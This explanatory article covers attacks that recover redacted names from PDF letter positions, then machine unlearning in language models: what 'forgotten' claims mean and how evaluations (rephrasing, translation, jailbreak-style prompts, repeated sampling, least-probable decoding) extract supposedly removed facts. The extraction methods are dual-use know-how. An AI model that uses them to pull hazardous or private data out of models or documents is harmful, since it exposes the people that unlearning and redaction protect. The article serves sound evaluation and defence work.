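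The 81% is the success rate of always guessing the most common surname among those that fit, with no way to tell which guesses are right. In an earlier version of the study, Bland and colleagues say that the positions uniquely identify a surname in 10-point Calibri in 14% of cases. A likely guess might be enough for a journalist looking for a lead, but someone about to accuse a person of being an informant would need a unique match.

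For a full name in Calibri, 3.7 of the 19.6 bits remain hidden. A guess succeeds 38% of the time because common names are much more likely to be correct than rare ones. If the remaining candidates were equally likely, there would be about 13 of them, and a guess would succeed about 8% of the time.

A smaller dictionary makes the attack more effective. With 566 country names, the success rate in Word documents was at least 96% in all three variable-width fonts. In the surname experiments, the attacker knew nothing about the hidden person beyond how common each name is. An attacker with a staff directory or a list of members of Congress would do better.

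### Mostly long lists in real files

Real documents are messier than simulated ones because people often process a PDF with other software after Word creates it. Bland and colleagues looked for vulnerable redactions in freedom-of-information releases, inspector general reports, a national security archive and a set of court filings.

The researchers began by examining 100 redactions by hand. Of these, 52 hid personal names and 26 hid phrases too long to attack. Another 17 hid numbers, which are safe from this method because the digits in most fonts have the same width. Three hid pronouns, which are trivial to guess. The researchers could not tell what the last two hid.

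The main test included only redactions on pages that matched Word's pattern of shifts exactly. The hidden text had to be clearly a name or, in the archive, a nationality. The redaction also had to be the first on its line, since a second gap would depend on what was in the first. This left 778 redactions: 711 in the freedom-of-information documents, 58 in the inspector general reports and nine in the archive.

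The program found no match for 421 of the 769 redacted names in the first two collections and returned one or more candidates for the other 348. It narrowed only three to a single name. The median list had 494 candidates out of about 7 million dictionary entries for the freedom-of-information documents, and 1,081 candidates for the inspector general reports. The program did much better on the archive redactions, narrowing five of the nine to a single term, because there were only 509 nationalities and similar terms to choose from.

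The published paper says these results used a dictionary of 15 billion first-and-last-name combinations. It also says the average list was 3,000 times shorter than the dictionary, which is hard to reconcile with 15 billion entries but fits the 7 million described in the earlier version.

Some of the lists probably did not include the real name. In court documents with overlay redactions, where the researchers could read the hidden names, 71.7% of names took a form their dictionary did not include. They therefore expected the program to find no match for about that share of the 769, but it found no match for 54.7%. The 17-point difference suggests that in about 17% of cases the program returned candidates even though the real name was not in the dictionary, as with Mason and Young.

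This estimate assumes that the two groups of documents hide names in similar forms. If it is right, about 131 of the 348 results that contained any candidates were misleading, or more than a third. The researchers tried to confirm their results for eight documents through web searches and found no case where the program's list lacked the right name, though they say such cases probably exist.

The researchers took names from court documents with overlay redactions, deleted them properly and ran the program on the result. When the dictionary contained the correct name, the program listed it every time. It returned 24 names for a man the paper calls "Mr. Hamilton" and 210 for "Ms. Schuyler". According to the earlier version of the study, his real name was the 14th most common on its list and hers was the 127th, so guessing the most common candidate would have produced the wrong person both times.

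Bland and colleagues conclude that the method rules out candidates but doesn't determine the redacted text. Ruling out candidates can still be enough to expose someone. Suppose 24 names fit the gap, and an employer suspects three people of talking to investigators. If only one of the three is on the list, the other 23 names don't protect that person.

### Defences that shrink the leak and one that prevents it

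Rasterising a page (turning it into an image) removes the numbers that record each letter's position. The gap left by a redaction is still visible, but an attacker can measure it only in pixels. Bland and colleagues tested this on ten lines from court documents, trying 235,560 names in each. The exact positions gave an average of 2,017 different widths, or about 11 bits of information. Rasterising at 300 dots per inch left only 252 distinguishable widths, or about 8 bits, and 600 dots per inch left 377, or about 8.6 bits.

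These figures are rough. They come from counting the possible widths, which overstates the leak if some widths are much more common than others. But the grey pixels that smooth the edges of letters may reveal a position to within a fraction of a pixel, so the researchers regard the figures as a lower bound.

Losing three bits makes the average list of candidates about eight times longer, which helps protect the redacted text when the list is drawn from the whole population but does little when the dictionary is short. In the eight-employee example, a pixel at 300 dots per inch is 0.24 points wide, so Perez and Clark become indistinguishable, but the other differences are still large enough to measure. A guess based on the gap would now be right six times out of eight instead of seven.

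The same limit applies to the page images Wyatt examined in the Epstein release, where a black box in the middle of a line can still show roughly how wide the hidden words were.

Rasterising also makes a document unsearchable unless someone runs character recognition afterwards. Recognition has to come after redaction, because if a scanned document is recognised first, the redaction tool works on a layer of text with recorded positions, and the attack works on that layer too.

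Another approach keeps the text but changes the spacing that can be measured. Edact-Ray can delete all the small shifts, convert the page to a fixed-width font and round each gap up to a whole number of characters, which leaves less than five bits of information about a typical redaction. This also changes the appearance of the entire page, and some organisations are legally barred from altering anything outside the redaction. The PDF Association's *Legal-Grade PDF Redaction*, a checklist for redaction software, deals with the font map by including the removal of unused characters and font metrics. It has no item for the positions of the remaining letters.

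Widening the redaction hides neighbouring words too, so the attacker has to guess a whole phrase from a single width. This helps less when those words are predictable. Covering "Mr." and "said" along with a surname adds little uncertainty if both are obvious from the sentence, because the attacker can subtract their widths and is left with the surname's width.

Language models are good at this kind of prediction, and *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) uses them to measure privacy. A model generates candidate texts for the gap, and the redaction counts as more private if many different ones are plausible. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) instead has Claude 3.5 Sonnet reconstruct the missing words and reports the fraction of redacted tokens it gets right. Neither measure includes the width of the gap. An attacker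 could use a model to propose phrases and the letter positions to reject those that do not fit, so a redaction that withstands either method alone might fail against both together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also dates from 2024, and a redaction that withstood it may not withstand a newer model.

The most secure method is to replace the sensitive words in the original document before making the PDF. The NSA's *Redacting with Confidence* (2005) gave instructions for doing this in Word, six years before the first Australian test. Nextgov's *NSA issues redacting guidelines* (2006) quotes its central rule, that sensitive information must be "actually removed from the original document" and not just hidden. If someone replaces "Lewis" with "REDACTED" and then saves the page as a new PDF, Word calculates every width and shift from "REDACTED", and the font map contains the letters of that word. The widths,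 shifts and font map can't reveal anything about Lewis, because the software that produced them never processed the name.

The replacement text must not depend on the text it replaces. Typing one x for every letter would reveal the length of the name, as redacting it in Courier does. The writer also has to start from a clean document, since a name left in the Word file's metadata could carry over into the PDF. The surrounding sentences may still identify the person, whatever software produced the page.

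Bland and colleagues call this probably the only perfectly secure defence, but it often can't be used. Courts and archives may have only the PDF. Replacing words can also move the text around them, which is a problem when readers need to trust that the rest of the document is unchanged. The equivalent for a language model is to train a new one without the unwanted material.

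## Stating exactly what the model is said to have forgotten

A developer who retrains a model without certain documents can truthfully say that the new model was not trained on them. The model may still be able to output the facts in those documents, because it may have learned them from other sources. "The model has forgotten X" can have at least four meanings, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another, so an audit starts by establishing which one the developer means.

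| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output claim | The model no longer gives X in its answers, under stated conditions | An answer containing X under those conditions | A rights holder or private person worried about what users see |
| Weights claim | Nobody can recover X from the weights by any method | A method that recovers X more reliably than guessing | A safety team about to publish the weights |
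| Reference claim | The model behaves like one that never trained on X | A difference too large to come from the randomness of training | A developer who wants to undo the effects of bad data |
| Records claim | The training records of X have no influence on the model | Evidence that one of the records, or a copy, shaped the weights | A person who never agreed to the use of their data |

These claims don't form a simple ranking from weak to strong. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* uses such a ranking, with suppression at the bottom and "true forgetting" at the top, where the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set. According to the survey, a model at the top level should withstand every attacker, including one who has the weights. That holds only if nothing else in the training data supports X. A retrained model that learned X from another source satisfies both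 the reference claim and the records claim, but still outputs X when asked.

Conversely, a developer who replaced every weight with a random number would satisfy the weights claim and the output claim, but the model would produce gibberish, unlike any reference model. About the only safe inference is that if nobody can recover X from the weights, the model can't output X except by chance or because the user supplied it.

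### Who needs which claim

In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) imagine a man named Dorian who was falsely accused of fraud in anonymous forum posts. The posts are gone, but a language model trained on them repeats the accusation when someone enters his name. A filter on the model's answers could stop that. Aslam and colleagues argue that Dorian could still object to the model holding the accusation, just as citizens could object to a state recording their movements even if it promised never to use the records. Answering that objection requires the weights claim.

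If Dorian complains that the company used posts about him without permission, he needs the records claim. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Bogen and colleagues suggest that in such a case it may not matter if the model can still infer things about him from data the company was entitled to use. Sometimes the law requires less. They cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results within the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

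A ruling in Munich gives rights holders reason to care about what a model's weights contain as well as what it outputs. The German music collecting society GEMA had sued Suno, a company that generates songs with AI, and Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reported on 31 July that Suno must pay damages. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists "reproduction through memorisation in the model" among the infringements. The court reasoned that the model contains a copy because people can get the original out of it, and compared it to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works imperfectly. A UK court had taken the opposite view in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. Where the Munich reasoning applies, filtering a model's output would leave an infringing copy in its weights.

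Which claim a safety team needs depends largely on who can get the weights. If users can only send prompts to the company's servers, a well-tested output claim may be enough. Deeb and Roger concede that removal is a stronger property than safety strictly requires, but they prefer it because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and easy to overestimate. Once the developer publishes the weights, an output claim offers little protection. Cooper and colleagues point out that even when a weights claim is true, a user can paste the missing information into the prompt and have the model reason about it.

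### Zero information about the answer

Deeb and Roger formally define the weights claim using the question of whether the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. In an imagined second world, the answer is 1949 and the training documents give that year. A developer in each world trains a model and then makes it unlearn the answer. If the unlearning worked, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. The two sets of weights would still differ because training involves randomness, but the differences would not depend on the year.

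In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning process has removed the answer if and only if the mutual information between U(θ) and Y is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

If both years are equally likely, the answer carries 1 bit of information. Suppose a method of reading the weights gives the right year 90% of the time in either world. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so the weights still carry at least 0.53 bits about the year. A method that is right 50% of the time extracts no information.

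A method that is right only 10% of the time also extracts 0.53 bits, because anyone who knows it is usually wrong can pick the other year. This matters for unlearning methods that push a model away from the truth. If the model always answers 1949 in our world and 1948 in the other one, its weights still carry the whole bit, even though its accuracy is zero in both worlds and it looks like it has forgotten perfectly.

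Deeb and Roger limit the definition to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess from the rest of what the model knows, because it doesn't work for other questions. Suppose the question is whether the WHO dates from the 12th century or the 20th. A model that had never seen the founding date would get this right just from knowing what the WHO is. Its weights would carry information about the answer, so it would fail the test despite having nothing to unlearn. To make it pass, a developer would have to destroy the model's general knowledge.

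Even the choice between 1948 and 1949 meets this condition only if the model has no other clues. A news story about the WHO's 75th anniversary in 2023 would let the model work out 1948 by subtraction.

Skills are even harder to specify. Deeb and Roger say their evaluation does not cover capabilities such as coding, because a capability is hard to divide into parts that reveal little about each other. This excludes much of what worries safety teams, since knowing how to carry out a cyberattack is more like a skill than a fact such as a date.

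Nobody can calculate this mutual information directly for a real model, because the developer can train it in only one world. Deeb and Roger instead estimate it by fine-tuning the model on some facts from the forget set and measuring its accuracy on the held-out ones. Goel and colleagues also measure mutual information, but their Y is whether a text belonged to the forget set. A model could fail their test by recognising a text it learned to avoid, even if it has lost the facts in that text. Readers therefore can't interpret a report of "residual information" without knowing what the information is about.

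### Removing records and suppressing outputs

According to Cooper and colleagues, neither removal nor suppression guarantees the other. For example, a developer could delete every document containing a certain phone number and retrain, and the new model might still generate that number from what it had learned about phone numbers in general.

They also give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. The training set contained no unlicensed copies of Mickey Mouse, but it included personal photographs in which he appeared. The model can still draw something that a court might find substantially similar to him.

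Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured this gap for text in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained models and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete, meaning it produced the last 25 tokens exactly when given the first 25. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these passages had near-duplicates or shorter fragments that the filter missed, and others were easy to predict, such as counting sequences. A stricter filter that also deleted partial matches lowered the figure to about 1%.

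So a records claim depends heavily on what counts as a record. A developer who deletes only exact copies could make a claim that is literally true and still leave the model able to recite the text. A stricter matching rule helps with accidental copies, but Liu and colleagues also showed that someone can evade such rules on purpose, by building training sets that contained no sequence of a chosen length from a target text yet taught a model to complete that text word for word.

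The boundary is even less clear when the target is an idea. Cooper and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. Removing every copyrighted image of him could leave photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween, but removing everything related to spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would take out far more than anyone intended.

### Returning the model to its earlier state

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for results that match retraining. Because training is partly random, they compare the whole range of models that each process could produce. If D is the training data and F the forget set, unlearning succeeds when

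Dist(models after unlearning F, models trained on D without F) ≤ τ,

where Dist is a chosen measure of distance and τ is the largest difference allowed. With τ at zero, the match is exact. The distance can be between weights or between behaviours. Most published methods would need another name under this definition, such as suppression, editing or refusal.

A model can pass a test of its answers and still fail to meet this definition. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that improves its model's mathematics by training it on another model's written reasoning without permission. If the company later has to make its model unlearn this material, the model must lose the general improvement, even if it already refuses to answer those particular problems, because the reference model would never have gained that improvement.

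Matching the reference model can also be the wrong goal. Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model might invent an answer to replace the one it has lost. If Dorian's model stopped calling him a fraud and made up some other crime, it could be behaving as the reference model would. They treat invented answers as a separate problem, which is consistent, but Dorian probably wouldn't consider his request fulfilled.

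In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning can return a model to the state it would have been in without the data. They began with Llama 3 8B, which got about 66% of 1,051 facts about 50 famous people right. They then trained it on passages containing false claims, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, mixed with true statements about other subjects. In one version of the experiment, this lowered its accuracy to 46%. The unlearning methods then had to restore the lost accuracy without being given the correct facts.

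The following results are for questions that the original model answered correctly and the corrupted one did not. KL divergence here is a method that pushes the model's predictions on the forget set as far as possible from what they were.

| Method | Correct answer restored | Different wrong answer | False answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimization | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| KL divergence | 39% | 50% | 11% |
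| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% |

Gradient ascent stopped the model from giving the planted answer 88% of the time, nearly as often as negative preference optimization, at 94%. But it was much worse at returning the model to its earlier state. It even damaged facts that the corruption had left alone, so overall accuracy fell further, to 35%, while negative preference optimization brought accuracy back to 63%.

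The correct answers must have come from the corrupted model itself, so training on false facts had hidden the true ones without erasing them. Unlearning methods that train a model on wrong answers may fail in the same way.

Recovery sometimes failed. In another experiment, Rezaei and colleagues put the names of five of the famous people into unrelated Wikipedia passages, for instance by replacing "John" with "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on those people fell from 67% to 31%, and no method raised it by as much as two points. The researchers could measure this only because they had added the bad data last and kept the original model. A developer who finds bad data scattered through pretraining has no such model to compare against.

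### How far the comparison with redaction holds

Someone checking a redaction can look where the words were and compare the file with the correct result, which is the original without those words. When checking whether a model has forgotten something, there is no known place to look, and it isn't obvious what the correct result would be.

According to *LACUNA* (2026), researchers have methods for identifying the weights that hold a fact, but no independent way to check the results. Testing one method against another shows only whether they agree. The paper also cites earlier work which found that targeting the identified weights was not what made unlearning succeed. *LACUNA* tries to provide an independent check by using test models in which the location of the knowledge is known.

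*QR-Erase* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite, since it found that information about a task is concentrated in a fairly small subset of layers. Both findings could be right, because the knowledge used for a whole task may be concentrated even if a single fact has several routes through the model. Even a few layers also contain a vast number of weights.

A model can also work out a missing fact from others it has kept. *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness* (2025) gives an example. After unlearning, a model seemed to have lost the fact that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still held that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties, and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place.

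*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this "superficial" unlearning. Deep unlearning would also remove enough of the supporting facts to block the deduction. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) notes that this means working backwards from the target to find which supporting facts to remove. Finding them all may be hard, because they need not be obvious. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models pieced together facts that no single training document stated, including that an unnamed city was Paris.

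Recovering a fact from a model is weaker evidence that the fact was stored there than recovering it from a file. A name that a reporter copies from under a black box was in the file, but a model that answers "1948" may have remembered the year, inferred it, taken it from the prompt or guessed. Only a comparison with a model that never learned the fact can distinguish these possibilities.

Nobody can read every fact out of a set of weights the way a careful checker can read every object in a PDF. Tests can therefore refute a claim that information is gone from the weights, but they can never fully confirm it.

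Other lessons from redaction do carry over to language models. Not seeing the information is weak evidence that it is gone, a test that finds nothing covers only the methods tried, and one missed copy can expose what was removed everywhere else. The letter-spacing attack is a closer parallel than the black box drawn over text, because the name had been removed and the attacker used what remained to narrow a list of candidates.

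A black bar hides a secret but also shows readers where it was. Similarly, *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) finds that the changes unlearning makes to a model's answers can let an outsider work out which questions the developer targeted, even if the answers stay hidden. If Dorian and a few others are the only people Dorian's model refuses to discuss, the refusals reveal who asked to be forgotten.

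### The parts of a checkable claim

Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers state whether a method is meant to remove information or only make it harder to access. This identifies the type of claim, but the developer also has to specify five things to make the claim checkable.

The first is the information, and naming a topic is rarely precise enough. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still output the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Anyone who claims that a model has forgotten certain facts should list them and say whether the claim also covers other facts that imply them. If the claim is about records, they should give the rule for deciding what counts as a copy.

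The claim also has to specify the model version, ideally by a hash of the weights, and whether it covers only the weights or also the filters around them. Aslam and colleagues note that Stability AI retrained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, without explicit images for version 2.0, but copies of earlier versions still circulate. A result for one model may not hold for another. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) changed only the model, keeping the data and unlearning algorithms the same. Models whose forget-set knowledge was less entangled with what they had to keep showed a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining.

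Access means what the person trying to recover the information can reach: the model's answers, the probabilities behind them, the activations or the weights. The threat model also specifies who that person is, what they already know and how much they can spend. An ordinary user who comes across a fact by accident, an attacker who tries jailbreaks without knowing the answer, and an attacker who retrains the model on a limited budget each require a different test.

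Finally, the claim needs a baseline. The best one is a reference model, but few developers can afford to retrain a large model to get one. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or a version saved before training on the unwanted data, if the developer explains what the substitute can and can't show.

"Our model has forgotten the pathogen data" specifies almost none of this. A developer could instead claim:

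> An attacker may use the weights we published on 1 March, half of the forget set and $10,000 of computing. On 200 four-option questions about the other half, the attacker cannot score more than 10 percentage points higher with these weights than with our reference model.

The margin is there because two models that were only guessing could easily score 8 points apart on 200 questions by chance. An attacker who succeeds within those limits, and can repeat the result on new questions, refutes the claim, though a failed attack does not prove it.

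## Testing the model's answers

The easiest way to challenge a claim of forgetting is to ask the model for the missing information. Anyone who can send it prompts can do this, and some services also return the probabilities behind each answer, which allows stronger tests. One correct answer can refute an output claim, but it counts against a weights claim only if a reference model would be less likely to give it.

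### Direct questions

A tester can turn every fact in the forget set into a plain question and compare the model's answers with the true ones. According to Yoon and colleagues, the most common evidence of successful forgetting in published work is that the model fails to give the true answer.

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft reported in *Who's Harry Potter?* that about an hour of fine-tuning had made a Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. About four months later, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* tested the same model more widely and found it answered questions about the books roughly as well as the original model. Yoon and colleagues now class the method as knowledge editing, because it overwrites the model's answers without removing the influence of the books.

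A model can also answer correctly without having memorised the answer. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them word for word. It got the next 10 tokens exactly right for 7.5% of passages in its training data, and for about 1.8% of passages from after its training cutoff, which it could not have memorised. Predictability could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a short one. Most forgotten facts are short, such as a name or a year, so a tester needs a reference model to know how often a model that never learned them would still get them right.

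### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure

Three public benchmarks dominate the evaluation of unlearning.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. A developer fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 questions and answers, then makes it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes. Since the authors don't exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning, and making a reference model takes little compute because the developer only has to fine-tune on the other authors. TOFU's main score tests whether the probability of the correct answer relative to wrong ones has the same distribution in the unlearned model as in the reference model.

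MUSE uses longer texts. In one version, the model must forget BBC news articles. In the other, according to *EvoMU* (2026), it must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it learned from a fan wiki about them. MUSE checks whether the model recites the texts, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether its outputs reveal that the texts were in the training data. It also measures the damage to the model's other abilities and how well a method works when requests to forget are large or repeated.

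WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions (*OpenUnlearning*, 2025) on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The model acquired this knowledge in its general training, so there is no ready-made reference model. Unlearning succeeds if the model's score falls towards the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Yoon and colleagues object that these scores often reward a model for not answering. Several later papers used TOFU without its reference model and counted any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. MUSE compares the model with a reference when it tests for privacy leaks, but for recitation and factual questions it treats a lower score as better. A model that refused every question would do well on those parts, although a reference model would sometimes get an answer partly right.

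TOFU may also make forgetting look easier than it is. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning went more smoothly when the model had first been fine-tuned on the facts it was to lose. Unlearning facts directly from a pretrained model was unstable, and the facts were prone to return. A developer who finds a pathogen paper or someone's address in the pretraining data is closer to this second case.

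*FAME* (2025) criticises TOFU and MUSE for using only English. All three benchmarks also test the model alone, but companies increasingly deploy models as agents that search files and call other software. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) placed invented personal details in a model's weights, its prompt or a store of documents, then searched the agent's entire record of work for them. In one case, a filter removed a date of birth from the reasoning and final answer, but the date remained in the results of a database lookup.

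When the details were in the prompt or the documents, tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE detected nothing, while an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B leaked the details on 22% to 86% of queries. The weights had never held the details, so the leaks were not a failure to forget, but they would still disprove a claim that the whole product does not output them. When the details were in the weights, none of 20 published unlearning methods demonstrably removed them.

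### Rephrased and multiple-choice questions

A model that seems to have forgotten a fact may only have learned to avoid particular wordings of a question. The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's invented authors, is a civil engineer. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B forget this using RMU. The model then produced gibberish when asked about Hsiao's father, but when asked about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", it answered that he was a civil engineer.

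On indirect questions like this, RMU reduced leakage by only 6.7% compared with the original model, and a guardrail that scrambles sensitive prompts reduced it by 11.2%. The researchers' own system, which checks each draft answer and rewrites any leak, reduced it by 69.2%. That system supports only a claim about the model's outputs, because it doesn't change the original weights and has to keep a list of the facts it is hiding.

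If a model fails to answer a direct question but answers an indirect one correctly, the information was probably suppressed rather than removed, provided the indirect wording doesn't give the answer away. If the model fails to answer both, a wording the tester didn't think of might still elicit the information.

Multiple-choice questions help when a model no longer produces coherent sentences, because it only has to pick a letter. But a model can score low even if it knows the answers. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested a model unlearned with negative preference optimization on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. It scored 26%, about the same as guessing. Given a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and without any options it wrote gibberish. The model was avoiding the four answers, so its score could not show whether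 it knew which one was right. Models also sometimes pick the wrong letter and then reveal hazardous information in their explanation.

### Questions in other languages

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, made it unlearn two authors in the same language or a different one, and questioned it in all five languages. For the unlearning, they trained the model to prefer some form of "I don't know" to the true answer. The scores below, out of 100, measure how often its answers matched the true ones in meaning, averaged over five random choices of authors.

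| Language of learning | Score in that language before unlearning | Same, after unlearning in that language | Same, after unlearning in English | Score in English after unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 | 3 |
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 | 3 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 | 2 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 | 1 |

After unlearning in English, an English-only test would have found almost none of the facts in any of these models. But the model that had learned the facts in Chinese still answered Chinese questions as well as before. It had scored only 8 in English before unlearning, so its English score would have been low whether or not the unlearning had worked.

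Xiang and colleagues found that forgetting tended to carry over better between languages that share a script or a family, and from languages with a lot of pretraining data. But unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score more than the German one, even though English is related to German and not to Turkish. The same general patterns appeared in a second model, Gemma2-9B. The models had learned all of the facts, which were simple, in fine-tuning, so the results may not hold for facts learned in pretraining.

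A correct answer in another language shows that the information survived the unlearning, but a wrong answer may only mean that the model cannot express the information in that language. Before any unlearning, the model that had learned the facts in English scored 11 on German questions. Telling it to answer those questions in English raised its score by 61 points. A tester should therefore vary the language of both the question and the answer, and include the language in which the model probably learned the fact.

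### Adversarial prompts

Adversarial prompts include hand-written jailbreaks and prompts found by automated search. Yoon and colleagues list them, along with rephrasing and translation, among the simple changes that often bring back supposedly forgotten content. Adversarial prompts matter most for hazardous knowledge, where the threat model includes people who will keep trying to extract it.

With enough searching, a tester may find a prompt that makes a model produce a text it never learned. Cooper and colleagues examined a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a longer quotation. The method got Llama 2 13B to output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The search result is therefore not evidence that the model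 memorised the Gretzky line, though it may well have done so.

The remedy is to run the same search, with the same budget, on facts the model cannot know. If it succeeds more often on the forget set, the weights probably still contain some of the information. If it doesn't, the result applies only to that search and budget, and a more skilled attacker may do better.

### Asking the same question many times

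Most published tests use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and so gives the same answer every time. Chatbots usually sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability. Sampling can therefore occasionally produce a fact that greedy decoding never does.

If one answer leaks the fact with probability p, it stays clean with probability 1 − p. All of k independent answers stay clean with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one leak is

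1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model reveals a fact in 1% of its answers, a tester who asks once will almost certainly not see it, but a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Even 100 answers without a leak do not rule out a leak rate of 3%, because a model with that rate would produce such a run about once in 20 attempts.

The formula applies to one question at a time, so it can give the wrong result for an average leak rate. Suppose one fact leaks in 2% of answers and another never leaks. The average rate is 1%, for which the formula gives a 63% chance of a leak within 100 answers. The actual chances are 87% for the first fact and 0% for the second, which average 43%. Readers can't tell from an average alone how exposed any one person is.

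*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) used this reasoning to ask how many queries an ordinary user would need to extract a training text. Reisizadeh and colleagues applied it to unlearning. They had small Llama models unlearn 20 of TOFU's authors, drew 200 answers to each question, and estimated how often at least one answer in a batch would reveal the fact:

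| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| Negative preference optimization | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of it | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Reference model | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

Given the last row, the researchers' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting is too strong. The reference model was never trained on these authors, but it answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 tries, because many of the answers are guessable. In an example from MUSE, a news article reports that a Polish bus route was renumbered from 666 to 669. A model trained without the article also produced 669 in one of 64 answers.

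The evidence that negative preference optimization left information behind is therefore the 12-point gap between its 74.5% leak rate and the reference model's 62.2%. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the reference model, so its 55.2% rate is not evidence that knowledge survived. RULE, which repeatedly finds the model's own leaking answers and trains against them, does very well on an output claim but fails a reference claim. A model without the information would produce the right answer by chance far more often than RULE's model does.

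### Reading the probabilities of words the model did not choose

Sampling is a slow way to find rare answers. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can instead multiply those of each token in a chosen text to get the chance that the model will produce the whole text.

Cooper and colleagues did this for *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, which had not undergone unlearning. For overlapping passages throughout the novel, they calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. They also scored a book by the same author from after the model's training cutoff, excluding quotations from older works, and used its highest score as the limit of what prediction without memorization could achieve. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel scored above that limit. But the limit was about 10⁻²¹, and drawing a passage with that probability would take around 3 × 10²¹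 attempts. With 100,000 attempts at each passage, a user could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book. A model can therefore pass any practical sampling test while most of a book remains in its weights.

Unlearning can even move the true answer to a place where it is easy to find. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They worded each question four ways, which made 6,400 question-and-answer pairs, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B until the models had memorised the answers. Then they applied five unlearning methods to one kind of information at a time, targeting 20 people for birth years or blood types and five people for postcodes or insurance numbers.

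One method combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. When asked for the postcodes, the unlearned DeepSeek model produced strings of digits such as "7766667888". It scored 100% for forgetting, which means that every character was wrong.

The researchers then decoded the same model's outputs differently. A Canadian postcode alternates letters and digits, so at each step they considered only the characters that the format allows and took the least probable one. This recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes' characters. For one invented person, the most probable characters spelled J7B1B1, while the least probable spelled the correct postcode, N5J2E7.

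This works because gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of the true answer. The correct character ends up at the bottom of the list, where it is as easy to spot as it was at the top.

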